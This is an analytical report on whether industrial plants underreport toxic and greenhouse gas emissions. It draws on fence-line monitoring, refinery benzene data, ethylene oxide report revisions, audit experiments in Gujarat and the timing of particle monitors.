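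The correction added 334 million pounds in total, more than doubling the figure for the ten hydrocarbons. It raised the inventory's national total for air releases by only 20%, because most of that total was other chemicals, such as hydrochloric acid and methanol. Among the states, Texas moved from third to first for air releases, and Louisiana from ninth to second.

The estimate depends on the assumption that plants elsewhere under-report as much as those in Houston did. Even within the Houston region, according to a note in the groups' report, plants in some areas seemed to release 13 to 14 times what they reported, while in a few others the error was only 20% to 90%. A single factor of about five is therefore wrong for most plants, although it may be roughly right for the region. The groups acknowledged that their results could not give accurate figures for particular plants, but they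 published a list of plants ranked by corrected releases. Eastman Chemical's plant in Longview, Texas, rose from 63rd to third on that list.

There was also some evidence of underreporting outside Texas. The groups cite a 2003 study of the Philadelphia area, which found more hydrocarbon pollution in the air than industry had reported, and Dutch aircraft measurements near Rotterdam, which had a similar result. These findings make it more likely that the problem was general, but they do not show by what factor emissions were underreported across the United States as a whole.

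### Measuring at the fence

Fence-line monitoring removes much of the doubt about where a chemical came from, because the plant is usually the nearest source by far. When EPA was preparing tighter rules for several industries, it required 20 plants to put monitors around their boundaries for a limited time: 11 large chemical plants, five plants that made coke (the baked coal that steelmakers use) and four iron and steel mills. EPA had already used a computer model to predict the concentration at each fence from the plant's own emissions estimates, its layout and wind patterns.

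Song (2025) compiled the test results for the first time in *EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution*, a ProPublica investigation. Some plants measured several chemicals, so the tests allowed 37 comparisons between measured and predicted levels. The measured level was higher in 36.

The gaps were often very large. At US Steel's Clairton Coke Works near Pittsburgh, benzene at the fence was 37 times the predicted level. At a Dow plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, vinyl chloride was 156 times the predicted level, and ethylene dichloride was 1,033 times. At a Formosa plastics plant in Point Comfort, Texas, ethylene dichloride was 69 times the predicted level. All three chemicals are carcinogens. Ten of the 20 plants would have broken the limits EPA later set for concentrations at the fence.

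Errors in the model also affect these ratios, so they can't be read as the factors by which plants understated their releases. In a model of this kind, doubling the emissions doubles the predicted concentration, so a reading 37 times the prediction would mean 37 times the reported emissions if everything else in the model were correct. But if the model placed a leaking tank in the middle of the site when it stood beside the fence, the monitor would record far more than predicted even if the plant had estimated the leak perfectly. If the true release was ten times the estimate and the model predicted half the concentration it should have for that estimate, the reading would be 20 times the prediction.

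Random errors of this sort should sometimes make the prediction too high. If each comparison were a coin toss, the chance of at least 36 out of 37 going the same way would be less than one in a billion. The comparisons are not independent, because several come from the same plant and all rely on similar modelling, but chance is still a poor explanation. Either plants generally underestimated their emissions, or the model's predictions at the fence were generally too low, or both.

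Benzene from traffic and other background sources does not explain the result at Clairton. According to Song, the predicted level was already higher than is typical for outdoor air. Adding an ordinary background level would therefore have less than doubled it, and the measured level would still have been more than 18 times the total. Canary Media's *As Trump delays steel pollution rules, study shows public health risks* gives the highest six-month average at Clairton as 25.9 micrograms of benzene per cubic metre, eight times a public-health threshold for long-term exposure.

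The emissions EPA modelled also did not come from the plants' Form Rs. Plants usually prepare both sets of figures by the same methods, mostly emission factors in the case of leaks, so an underestimate in one probably appears in the other, though this is not certain for any given plant. Boeing's Portland factory gave state and federal regulators chromium figures that differed more than 700-fold, and the higher figure was the one in the inventory.

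The 20 plants do not represent the other 21,000 or so in the inventory, because EPA chose industries that it was about to regulate more strictly. Cary Secrest, who inspected industrial plants for EPA for 20 years, told Song that underestimates are most likely at sites with extensive networks of pipes, valves, pumps and tanks, and that chemical manufacturers and coke plants are vulnerable to leaks. A furniture factory that buys solvent by the drum and lets it evaporate has fewer places where emissions could be missed. Song's article also gives only some of the ratios, including the most striking ones, and does not give a typical value for the 37.

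When Song asked EPA about the results, the agency acknowledged a "discrepancy" but said "we have not determined the cause". It said it would look into the question as it reconsidered the rules.

### What causes the gaps at refineries

Measurements at three oil refineries provide some evidence about causes. Since 2018, a separate rule has required refineries to measure benzene at their fences. Two modelling experts, Andrew Gray and Ranajit Sahu, worked with the Environmental Integrity Project to compare the 2019 readings with reported emissions. They used the same modelling software as EPA to predict benzene levels from the reported emissions, and subtracted the contribution of nearby sources from the readings. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *New study: refineries under-reported benzene emissions by as much as 28-fold*, the remaining benzene was seven times the predicted level at Houston Refining,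 28 times at the Pasadena Refinery, also near Houston, and 27 times at the Navajo Refinery in Artesia.

Accidents explain part of the gap between monitored and reported emissions. Gray estimates that a leaking tank at Navajo released more than eight tons of benzene between late March and May, over three times what the refinery reported for the whole year. At Pasadena, emissions during an upset in late October ran at more than 200 times the average rate the refinery had reported. If they stayed that high for the full two-week monitoring period, the upset alone released nearly eight times the reported annual total.

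These are large amounts, but they do not add up to 27 or 28 times the reported emissions. The rest could come from smaller leaks that nobody found, or from errors in the model. The tank may also have stood directly upwind of a monitor, in which case it would account for more of the benzene at the fence than its tonnage suggests.

The size of the gap also depends on which figures are compared. Song describes an unnamed refinery in New Mexico where average benzene was more than 100 times the level EPA's model had predicted from earlier reports. If this is the Navajo Refinery, two comparisons of the same site differ by a factor of about four. Different years, emissions reports or monitors could explain the difference. The evidence that these refineries released more benzene than they reported is strong, since even the smallest gap is sevenfold, but there is little reason to trust the exact multiples.

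### Port Neches and monitoring by outsiders

The Port Neches measurements, published in December 2026, were taken near the Indorama plant, which reports releasing more ethylene oxide to the air than any other site in the country. The plant reported just over eight tons for 2023 and 6.9 tons for 2024. In EPA's earlier fence-line tests, ethylene oxide readings at the plant were seven times the limit the agency later set.

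The Environmental Integrity Project collected its August samples in canisters. One site averaged 172 parts per trillion of ethylene oxide over five days, more than twice the average at either of the other two sites. The gas is difficult to measure at such low levels, so the project's partners also ran three continuous analysers at that site. The analysers gave similar results to the canisters, so a faulty instrument is unlikely to have produced the numbers.

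The project was designed to estimate the health risk to residents and compare measuring techniques, not to check the plant's reports. Five days of air samples cannot confirm or refute an annual total, because the wind may have blown towards the sampling sites more often than usual that week, or the plant's emissions may have been unusually low or high. The samples also cannot be compared with a reported figure yet, because the plant's inventory report for 2026 is not due until July 2027.

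In 2024, EPA's modelling put the cancer risk from the plant's emissions at 2,000 in a million, or 20 times the agency's limit for acceptable risk. Since that limit corresponds to 11 parts per trillion, EPA's figure implies roughly 220. All three August readings were lower, which suggests that the air near the homes was no dirtier than EPA modelled. The readings do not rule out under-reporting, however, because EPA's estimate may apply to a more exposed spot than any of the three sites.

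To test the plant's reports, researchers would need to sample upwind and downwind for much longer, record the wind throughout, and use a model to estimate how much the plant released. The model would introduce the same kind of errors that complicate the fence-line results, but a longer record would reduce the effect of an unusual week.

Vehicle-mounted instruments can cover more ground, but they usually spend a short time at each place. The Allegheny County Health Department's *Preliminary Mobile Air Monitoring Results* describes monitoring near Clairton in 2025, after an explosion at the coke works. The department and its partners detected hydrocarbons and other toxic chemicals typical of coke-making, and noted that these compounds already appeared in the plant's annual emissions inventories. This supports the plant's list of chemicals, but the department did not compare the measured amounts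 with the reported ones.

In a 2016 internal slideshow about the inventory, which ProPublica quotes, EPA predicted that the spread of personal pollution monitors could lead people to question whether the reported data matched "'real' levels". ProPublica found in 2021 that nobody had studied the inventory's overall reliability.

Some checks on reported figures don't need air monitors. *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers as a Cornerstone of Global Chemicals Management*, a 2026 review of similar inventories worldwide, notes that scientists still lack standard tools for checking past reports. It tries one such tool on coal-fired power stations. The method combines the mercury each station reported releasing to the air with separate data on the station's activity to calculate the emission factor implied by its report. A station whose factor is far from the others has probably made a mistake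 or runs very different equipment. But the method would miss the error if every station used the same wrong factor.

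## Are the wrong figures mistakes or evasion?

An air monitor can show that a reported figure is too low, but not why. In 2019, three US senators asked EPA's inspector general to assess whether plants were withholding data from the inventory deliberately or unintentionally, according to ProPublica. The reason affects the remedy. EPA can send a letter to a manager who has never heard of section 313, but it needs to inspect the plant if the manager is inventing numbers.

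A plant's managers may not know they have to report, or they may make an honest mistake in the report. They may also choose the permitted method that gives the lowest number, or report a number they know is false.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Ignorance of the duty | Missing forms are most common at plants without legal or environmental staff, and those plants file once someone tells them |
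| Honest error | Mistakes go in both directions and do not grow when a low figure becomes more valuable |
| Most favourable permitted method | The plant can show a valid calculation, but it changes methods mainly when the change lowers the figure |
| Falsehood | The plant's own records contain a different figure from the one it reported |

A reader cannot tell from the figure on the form whether an error is a mistake or evasion. The hypothetical plant with 2,000 valves would report the same 3,500 pounds whether its managers trusted the emission factor, chose it because it was the lowest available, or knew about the worn valves and kept quiet. Even a general tendency to report too little does not prove bad faith, because it is easier to overlook a leak than to count one twice.

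### Plants that never file

The GAO estimated in 1991 that about a third of the plants that should have reported in the inventory's first years did not (cited in Evans, Gilpatric and colleagues, 2006, *Managerial incentives for compliance with environmental information disclosure programs*). *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting* (Brehm and Hamilton, 1996) used data on Minnesota plants in 1991 to test whether such plants were evading the law or did not know about it.

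Official records include only the violators that regulators caught. If the law covers half the plants in a group, 30% of those violate it and regulators catch a tenth of the violators, the records show violations at 1.5% of the group. They also make large plants look worse than small ones if inspectors mostly visit large plants. Brehm and Hamilton therefore used a statistical model that jointly estimates whether the law covers a plant, whether the plant violates it and whether regulators detect the violation.

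Brehm and Hamilton found that signs of ignorance explained violations better than signs of evasion. The violators tended to be small plants that released or shipped out small amounts of chemicals. Firms with the largest sales and subsidiaries of larger companies were less likely to violate. Brehm and Hamilton attributed this to such firms having specialist staff who knew the rules.

Evans and colleagues point out a weakness in this argument. A parent company's lawyers and environmental staff also make it cheaper to comply, so subsidiaries would file more often even if every manager knew the law and some skipped the form to save money. Still, EPA's site surveys also suggest ignorance, since most of the missing forms they found were due to oversight or bad arithmetic.

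If the plants that failed to report are mostly small, their absence matters more to their neighbours than to the national total. But the Minnesota study measured only failure to report. A plant that files a form every July knows it has to report, so ignorance of the law cannot explain why its figure is too low.

### Errors that companies admit

ProPublica checked 200 high-risk plants, and 29% of the 109 that answered admitted mistakes. Many of the mistakes were trivial, and many were overstatements. The overstatements look like honest errors, because a company gains nothing by making its plant appear to endanger a neighbourhood.

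Because 91 plants did not answer, the error rate for all 200 could be anywhere from about 16%, if none of those plants had made a mistake, to about 61%, if all of them had. The other 71% of the plants that answered confirmed their figures, but Boeing had also confirmed its chromium figures when EPA asked about them.

A larger problem is that both the choice of plants and the plants' answers make overstatements easier to find than understatements. Suppose two plants each release 1,000 pounds of a carcinogen, but one reports 3,000 pounds and the other 300. The first appears on a map of high-risk places, gets a call from a reporter and has good reason to correct its form. The second does not appear on the map, and if a reporter called it anyway, correcting the form would bring bad publicity and perhaps a fine.

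Correcting only the overestimates can make the inventory's total less accurate, even if every correction is right. Suppose ten plants each release 1,000 pounds, but five report 1,500 and five report 500. Their reported total of 10,000 pounds is correct. If only the plants that reported too much fix their figures, the total drops to 7,500 pounds, a quarter below the true amount.

ProPublica told the companies it had found that their emissions raised the estimated cancer risk nearby, and it acknowledged that fear of bad publicity might have prompted some of the reductions. After publication, three more plants told its reporters that they were revising their figures downwards.

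### The ethylene oxide revisions

In 2016 EPA concluded that ethylene oxide was 30 times more carcinogenic than it had thought. In 2018 it applied the new estimate to plants' emissions in a national assessment and found that more than 100 census tracts exceeded its limit for acceptable cancer risk from air pollution, mostly because of this gas. The Intercept's *Trump EPA Invited Companies to Revise Pollution Records of a Potent Carcinogen* (2021) found that seven companies then revised past inventory reports for 12 plants, removing almost 270,000 pounds of ethylene oxide from the record.

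In January 2019, residents of Lake County, Illinois, were preparing a presentation about the Vantage Specialty Chemicals plant in Gurnee when they happened to notice that the figures they had downloaded a few months earlier had since changed. Vantage had revised its reports for every year from 2010 to 2016 on a single day in October 2018.

| Plant | First report for 2016 (pounds) | Revised report for 2016 (pounds) | Change |
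|---|---|---|---|
| Vantage, Illinois | 11,547 | 1,126 | −90% |
| Union Carbide, Louisiana | 35,858 | 13,883 | −61% |
| Sasol, Louisiana | 14,744 | 1,495 | −90% |

Some of these revisions may well have been corrections. Sasol said it tested some of its pollution controls in 2019 and found it had been over-reporting for several years. Most inventory figures rest on weaker evidence than an equipment test. Edwards Lifesciences, which has a plant in Puerto Rico, said an EPA regional office had asked it in 2018 to revise two years of reports because it was over-reporting under EPA's guidance. EPA denied that its inventory programme had asked any plant to revise because of the new cancer estimate.

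The timing also has an innocent explanation. EPA can fine a plant for under-reporting, so a high emissions estimate was the safe choice while few people cared about the gas. Once the estimate of its cancer risk rose, high emissions figures could hurt companies, which gave them a reason to pay for more accurate ones.

The companies' changes to old reports also count slightly in their favour. EPA's *TRINA Chemical Profiles* gives a 38% fall in reported air releases of ethylene oxide between 2014 and 2023. Vantage and Union Carbide both lowered their 2014 figures, which makes that fall look smaller. A company that only wanted to appear to be improving would have left its old figures alone. But residents had begun to sue over past exposure, which gave companies a separate reason to lower their past figures.

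One reason to doubt the revisions is that companies stood to benefit from lower figures. If risk is proportional to pounds released, a thirtyfold rise in the cancer estimate makes a plant look 30 times as dangerous. Vantage's 90% reduction for 2016 would bring that down to about three times. The figures could also affect regulation. According to Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026), EPA decided in 2006 that plants using ethylene oxide to sterilise products needed no further controls, but later found that the risk to people exposed to the gas was 10 to 100 times what it had understood. ProPublica reported that EPA then used the industry's own figures to identify about a quarter of nearly 100 sterilising plants as posing unacceptable risks.

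Several companies also gave little explanation. Union Carbide told a consultant who worked with local residents that its earlier numbers had been mistaken. Its parent company, Dow, attributed the change to better science and technology, and Vantage declined to comment. Even Sasol's 2019 test shows what its equipment released in 2015 only if the equipment worked equally well in both years.

Vantage's revised figures were 25% of the original for 2012, 34% for 2013 and 10% for 2016. If Vantage had only replaced one wrong emission factor for the whole plant, the ratio would have been the same every year. The company must have changed something else too, or corrected only part of the total, but outsiders cannot tell which without its calculations.

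Eastman Chemical's explanation was that regulators had asked whether it had updates, and that its staff had already begun checking past estimates "to ensure we did not overstate" emissions. All the revisions that The Intercept details were downward, but a search for overstatements would produce only downward revisions even if each new figure was accurate.

Selective correction therefore fits the evidence better than wholesale falsification or an even-handed review. A plant can correct selectively by choosing which numbers to recheck, without falsifying any. To find out which happened at a particular plant, someone would have to compare its old and new calculations, as Oregon's regulators could for Boeing.

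### When understating pays

Economists usually treat compliance as a calculation about costs. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) summarise the standard model, from Gary Becker's work in 1968, in which firms comply if the chance of being caught and the penalty are both high enough relative to the cost of complying. For a firm that gains *g* by understating its releases, faces a penalty *F* and has a probability *p* of detection, the condition for deterrence is:

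p × F > g

Suppose a plant saves $20,000 by reporting a low figure and would pay a $70,000 penalty if caught. The penalty deters the plant only if the chance of being caught exceeds 20,000/70,000, or about 29%. Doubling the penalty would halve that threshold.

The actual chance of detection appears to be far lower. More than 21,000 plants filed reports in 2020, and EPA brought five enforcement actions over inventory violations that year, according to The Intercept. If a tenth of the plants had understated their releases and all five actions had been against them, the chance of detection would have been about 0.24%. A penalty would then have to exceed $8.4 million to deter a $20,000 gain. Even this estimate of the chance is high, because EPA's penalties are almost always for failing to file. Enforcement has probably weakened since 2020. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries,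 Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes EPA retreating from its role in guarding clean air and water.

The "reasonable estimate" standard lowers the chance further, because an inspector has to discover that a figure is too low and then prove that the estimate was unreasonable. If the chance of discovery is 30% and the chance of then proving the case is 10%, the chance of both is 3%. Even an inspector who found the worn valves at the invented plant might not be able to prove the estimate unreasonable, since the plant could argue that it was reasonable to use a published factor.

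For a company that picks the most favourable permitted method, *p* is therefore close to zero, so even a large penalty has little effect. The basis of an estimate can also be hard to examine. Keri Powell, an air-permit lawyer, told The Intercept that even the government sometimes can't see it without paying a large fee to the industry group that produced it.

Yet most plants do not report zero, which suggests fines are not their only concern. Les Carlough, a policy adviser at Oregon's environmental regulator, reported that 70% of companies in a survey believed the agency would almost definitely discover a significant violation. The same share thought breaking the rules could not save them much money, because the risk of exposure and bad publicity was too great. They worried less about the fine. These answers concern Oregon's environmental rules in general, and companies may have told a regulator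 what it wanted to hear. A company that thinks detection is likely will act accordingly, but this protects the inventory only if outsiders could plausibly expose a falsely low figure.

A low figure may also benefit a manager rather than the company. Evans and colleagues model three division managers who compete for a promotion and can cheat by polluting more than the company wants and hiding it. A senior official could then certify a false form in good faith. In the model, the company audits managers with some probability and disqualifies any cheat it finds. If cheating raises a manager's chance of winning from a third to a half, and disqualification is the only punishment, the company must audit more than a third of the time to stop it. If a manager who is caught also loses as much as the promotion is worth, auditing one time in nine is enough. These odds are invented for illustration, but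 the formula comes from the paper.

### Evidence from greenhouse gas reports

Researchers have looked for deliberate misreporting more directly in corporate greenhouse gas figures. Unlike the inventory's figures, these usually cover a whole company, and most US companies that publish them do so voluntarily. But companies estimate these emissions themselves, as they do for the inventory, and researchers can compare the estimates with satellite data or with later versions of the same figures.

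*Emissions dissonance* (Lepere, Maso and colleagues, 2025) compared the direct emissions that 279 companies reported for 2022 with estimates from Climate Trace, a project that draws on satellites and ground sensors. Direct emissions are those from sources the company owns or controls. Seventy-five companies reported emissions at least 20% below the estimate. For the median company in that group, the estimate was about three and a half times the reported figure.

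Climate Trace's estimates for oil and gas sites also rely on engineering models, and it publishes no margin of error for them. That matters because 33 of the 75 were US energy companies. The comparison also depends on dividing each site's emissions correctly among its owners. The comparison supports the view that many companies underreport, but not that they do so on purpose.

Zhang, in *Carbon Emission Underreporting*, compared satellite data with companies' filings to EPA to look for a motive. Companies were more likely to under-report if they were more visible to the public, faced more shareholder pressure to become greener, or had to take part in a cap-and-trade scheme, where emissions cost money. Ignorance would not produce this pattern, since prominent companies can afford specialists. The pattern also counts against the idea that public pressure makes disclosure work.

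Companies can also lower their figures within the rules. Buchan, in *Companies may be ‘gaming’ their reported emissions, study suggests*, describes research at King's Business School which found that choosing among three approved sets of emission factors could change a company's reported emissions by as much as 5.4% on average. This is small compared with the gaps that satellites suggest, but it could be enough to make a small rise in emissions look like a fall. Industries can try to change the rules too. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data*, describes the oil and gas industry trying to weaken methane reporting while keeping the federal reporting system it relies on.

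Unlike the ethylene oxide revisions, companies' corrections to their greenhouse gas figures usually go up. A study published in *Nature Climate Change* in November 2025 examined reports by 724 companies in the S&P 500 between 2010 and 2024. According to *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* (Harvey, 2025), companies later changed 58% of their estimates, usually because the first figure had been too low. The study's preprint, *Widespread Revisions of Self-Reported Emissions by Major U.S. Corporations*, found that the understated emissions were more than twice the overstated ones, and that changes in measurement method did not explain which figures companies revised.

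In an earlier version of their paper, based on 900 disclosures by 276 companies, Cohen and Rouen (2025) inferred from this imbalance that at least some of the misstatements were not errors. Rouen suggested in an interview for OneStop ESG's *Harvard Study Finds 74% of S&P 500 Companies Revised Their Emissions* that a company might report a low figure to meet a short-term target and quietly correct it years later. But honest omissions would also produce more upward corrections than downward ones. Raising an old figure can also make a company's later reductions look larger. If a company reports 100 tonnes one year and 95 the next, its reported emissions fall by 5%. If it later raises the first figure to 110, the reported fall becomes 14%.

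The threat of regulation exposed many errors. In March 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US public companies, began consulting on climate disclosure rules. Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues (2025), in *Emissions Restatements after the SEC’s Request for Public Input on Climate-Related Disclosures*, counted changes of at least 5% to previously reported direct emissions. Public companies made such changes in 2.6% of company-years before the consultation and 12.2% afterwards. This increase was 6.1 percentage points larger than the one at private companies, which the SEC does not oversee.

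Both upward and downward changes became more common, which suggests that many companies had made honest mistakes but had not looked hard for them. The median upward change was about 22%, compared with 12% for downward changes. Companies that raised their figures later invested more in cutting emissions.

*Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?* (Gipper, Sampson and Shi, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of intent. The researchers studied 896 public companies from 2012 to 2021 and 480 prominent climate controversies involving particular companies. They predicted each company's emissions from its production and technology, then compared the prediction with the emissions the company reported. In the four years after a controversy, companies were more likely to report less than predicted, and the gaps were larger. Scandals over social issues had no such effect.

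A company that had really cut its emissions could also fall below the prediction. To check for this, Gipper and colleagues looked at whether companies had sold polluting assets, invested in cleaner technology or developed green patents. The under-reporting was concentrated among companies that had done none of these. It was also greater at companies that relied more on estimates than on direct measurement, and most inventory figures are estimates. The test is not conclusive, because some companies may have cut emissions in cheaper ways that these measures miss, such as better maintenance.

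Gipper and colleagues' other test, which does not depend on predicted emissions, looks at when companies restate their past emissions. Under the main accounting standard, a company that buys or sells a business should restate them so that the trend compares like with like. Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes a year and sells a factory that emits 30. If it restates its past emissions, the trend stays level at 70 tonnes. If it doesn't, its emissions seem to fall by 30%. After a purchase, restating makes the company look better because it prevents an apparent rise. The study found that the same company was more likely to restate in years when it bought businesses and less likely in years when it sold them. Ignorance of the rule is a poor explanation for this pattern, because companies followed the rule more often when it made their trend look better.

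Researchers could try something similar with the inventory, since Form R records the type of method used to produce each figure. If plants switched methods mainly in years when the switch lowered their reported releases, honest error would be an unlikely explanation.

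## What changes when plants must measure or be audited?

A plant that estimates its releases can choose its own method, and EPA rarely sees the calculation. In 2018, oil refineries had to start measuring benzene in the air at their fences, which took away much of this freedom for that chemical. Regulators in Oregon and the Indian state of Gujarat have instead tried having someone else check the figures that plants supply.

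### Benzene samplers at the refinery fence

EPA issued the refinery rule in 2015, after the Environmental Integrity Project and the legal group Earthjustice sued on behalf of people living near refineries in Texas and Louisiana. Refineries release benzene mainly from tanks, leaks and wastewater. EPA estimates that these fugitive emissions make up 85% of the total, so instruments in the stacks would miss most of the benzene.

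Small tubes around each refinery's boundary absorb benzene from the air for two weeks, and a laboratory then analyses them. According to EPA's *Fenceline Monitoring Data Collection and Reporting*, the refinery subtracts the lowest reading from the highest, which is meant to remove benzene that has drifted in from elsewhere. If the highest tube shows 14 micrograms per cubic metre and the lowest shows 2, the result for those two weeks is 12. The refinery averages its latest 26 results, which cover a year, and reports every quarter to EPA, which publishes the data.

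If the yearly average is above 9 micrograms, the refinery must look for the cause. It must start within five days and finish the search and its first repairs within 45 days. If the next two-week result is still above 9, or the repairs will take longer than 45 days, it must send regulators a plan with completion dates. Exceeding 9 micrograms does not break the rule, but failing to look for the cause or take suitable action does. The rule sets no deadline for getting back below the level.

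According to *The EPA Should Enhance Oversight to Ensure that All Refineries Comply* (2023), by EPA's Office of Inspector General, EPA modelled the emissions that refineries had reported, assuming they all had the required pollution controls, and concluded that none should exceed 9 micrograms at the fence. The figure is a modelled maximum, not a health limit, so a higher reading suggests that the controls are not working, the reported emissions were too low, or the model was wrong.

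### What happened to the benzene

Average benzene levels at refinery fences have halved since monitoring began, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Benzene Pollution from Oil Refineries Decreased Nationally in Recent Years*, a summary of the group's study of 119 refineries from 2018 to 2023. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Cancer-Causing Benzene Pollution from U.S. Refineries Down Significantly* reports that the number of refineries with a yearly average above 9 micrograms fell from 12 at the end of 2020 to 11 at the end of 2021, nine at the end of 2022, and six out of 115 at the end of 2023.

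A new emission factor cannot explain this decline, as it could a fall in reported releases. But refineries can still influence the result, because EPA lets some of them deduct benzene that comes from neighbours or from exempt equipment on their own sites. EPA's auditors found that the three refineries making the largest deductions had calculated them with a computer model, although the rule requires extra monitors. If the model overestimates the neighbours' benzene, the refinery looks cleaner than it is. Five refineries had also failed to report at least two weeks of data. The Environmental Integrity Project thought the decline still looked significant after allowing for the deductions.

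One of the largest falls was at the Navajo refinery in Artesia, New Mexico, where a leaking tank had released tons of benzene in 2019. Its worst two-week result was 998 micrograms, which would have brought the yearly average to 38 even if the other 25 results had been zero.

EPA's *Enforcement Alert* (2025) describes what appears to be the same refinery, without naming it. The company traced the benzene to a tank, and the readings began to fall when it took the tank out of service and rose again when it put the tank back. EPA settled the case in spring 2025, its first under the rule, and the company agreed to deal with other sources and install real-time monitors. Navajo's yearly average, after deductions, had already fallen from 25 micrograms at the end of 2020 to 2 at the end of 2023. Navajo is probably also the New Mexico refinery that, according to Song, had measured over 100 times the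 level EPA modelled and met the standard by 2022.

A single refinery like this can strongly affect a national average. The highest yearly average in EPA's account of the case is 290 micrograms. A drop from 290 to 2 at one refinery would lower a simple average of 118 refineries by about 2.4 micrograms, even if nothing changed at the other 117. One refinery can change the number of refineries above 9 micrograms by at most one, and that number also halved.

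### Did measuring or the duty to repair do the work?

The same rule required refineries to measure and to make repairs, so researchers cannot compare refineries that only measured with those that had to do both. But measurement alone may not be enough. In the Artesia case, the company knew where the benzene was coming from and still put the tank back into service.

The duty to repair did not always bring benzene down either. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that 25 of 118 refineries exceeded the level between January 2018 and September 2021. Thirteen of them then recorded at least ten more two-week results above 9 micrograms, and three never got their yearly average back down. The auditors also examined four refineries that had submitted repair plans, and only one stayed at or below 9 micrograms for the next five two-week periods. At the Galveston Bay refinery in Texas, the average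 rose every year, from 8.6 micrograms in 2018 to 19.8 in 2021, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Nearly Half of U.S. Refineries Releasing Benzene*. At the end of 2023, the refinery was no longer above the level.

Results also varied widely between states, although every refinery had to follow the same federal rule. Benzene levels at refineries in Texas and Louisiana averaged more than five times those in California and Washington. Size does not explain the difference. The TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, averaged 18 micrograms, while Marathon's Los Angeles refinery processed about 50 percent more oil and averaged 1.8. Dan Peters, who worked on the Environmental Defense Fund study, told the nonprofit publication Capital & Main that states do much of the enforcement and that some have extra rules. TotalEnergies said it had since spent millions of dollars on reductions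 and that its average had fallen to 6.43.

Yet formal enforcement was too rare to explain much of the national decline. The auditors examined the nine refineries with the worst readings. By September 2021, state and local regulators had taken no enforcement action against any of them, and EPA had acted against only one, Artesia. Some regulators said the rule was hard to enforce because it set no deadline for getting below 9 micrograms.

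The most likely explanation is that measurement and the duty to act worked together. The samplers showed which side of the site the benzene was coming from, and the rule gave managers a reason to pay for repairs before a regulator stepped in. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of new air monitors in China, also suggests that measurement works partly by helping regulators. After the monitors were installed, officials took more and better-targeted action against local firms, and pollution fell.

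### Oregon checks the calculations

Regulators can also check a figure without measuring anything, by asking the plant how it arrived at the number. Oregon's Department of Environmental Quality, whose records exposed Boeing's mistake, does this with every plant. J.R. Giska, an air-quality engineer at the department, told ProPublica that the inventory's checks fall well short of the department's. Because it has found discrepancies in the inventory, the department does not usually consult it. Local campaigners had also lost faith in EPA's figures and pushed the state to build its own database, under a law called Cleaner Air Oregon.

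Submitting its calculation takes a plant little extra work, since the calculation is already done. The state mainly needs staff who can understand it. A reviewer can see whether a plant has counted its purchases as releases, as Boeing did. Over several years, a reviewer could also notice if a plant changed its method only when the change lowered its figure.

A reviewer who only reads calculations will miss the same errors that EPA's site surveyors missed, such as an emission factor that is too low. The Boeing case shows that a review can catch a very large error, but one case is little evidence of how many smaller errors get through.

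### Auditors in Gujarat

An outside auditor can take new measurements, but may have reasons not to report them honestly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, sampled the plant's wastewater and stack gas, and sent the results to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, though an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

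The low fees suggested that many auditors were not doing proper audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and worked with the regulator to change the system for those plants' 2009 and 2010 audits.

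| | Ordinary audit | New audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |

In a back-check, staff from an engineering college visited the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

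The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed the plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution under the new one, so the difference came from the auditors' incentives rather than a better choice of auditors.

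Duflo and colleagues also found that, about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants) lower at plants with the new audits. The plants with the highest readings made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an honest audit, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them and could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

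This is stronger evidence than the refinery data because plants were randomly assigned to the new audits. But those plants got every change at once, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, back-checks would do little if auditors still won customers by being lenient. The effect on pollution may be smaller where an honest figure has no legal consequence, as under the Toxics Release Inventory.

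Assigning auditors may not keep them independent if they can do other business with those they audit. China assigns outside firms to run cities' air monitors, and *Strategic Capture of Monitors* finds that the assignments are unrelated to a city's economic or environmental characteristics. Some cities signed other contracts with the firm that ran their monitors, and measured pollution dropped around the time they signed. If only the readings fell, and not pollution itself, the contracts gave those cities another way to pay the firm checking them.

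### Polluting when the monitor is off

Plants can also time their pollution to avoid monitors that run only part of the time. The best evidence concerns fine particles, which EPA regulates separately from the chemicals in the inventory. To save money, EPA lets many particle monitors run only one day in six, and it used to publish the dates online in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air near these monitors on days when they ran and days when they didn't.

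Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The average gap is small because it appeared mostly when a county's recent pollution had been close to the federal limit. It was over 7% then, and almost zero when the same county's air had been good. Zou found no gap at monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor closed. Weather cannot easily explain this, because it does not follow a six-day cycle that starts and stops with the monitor.

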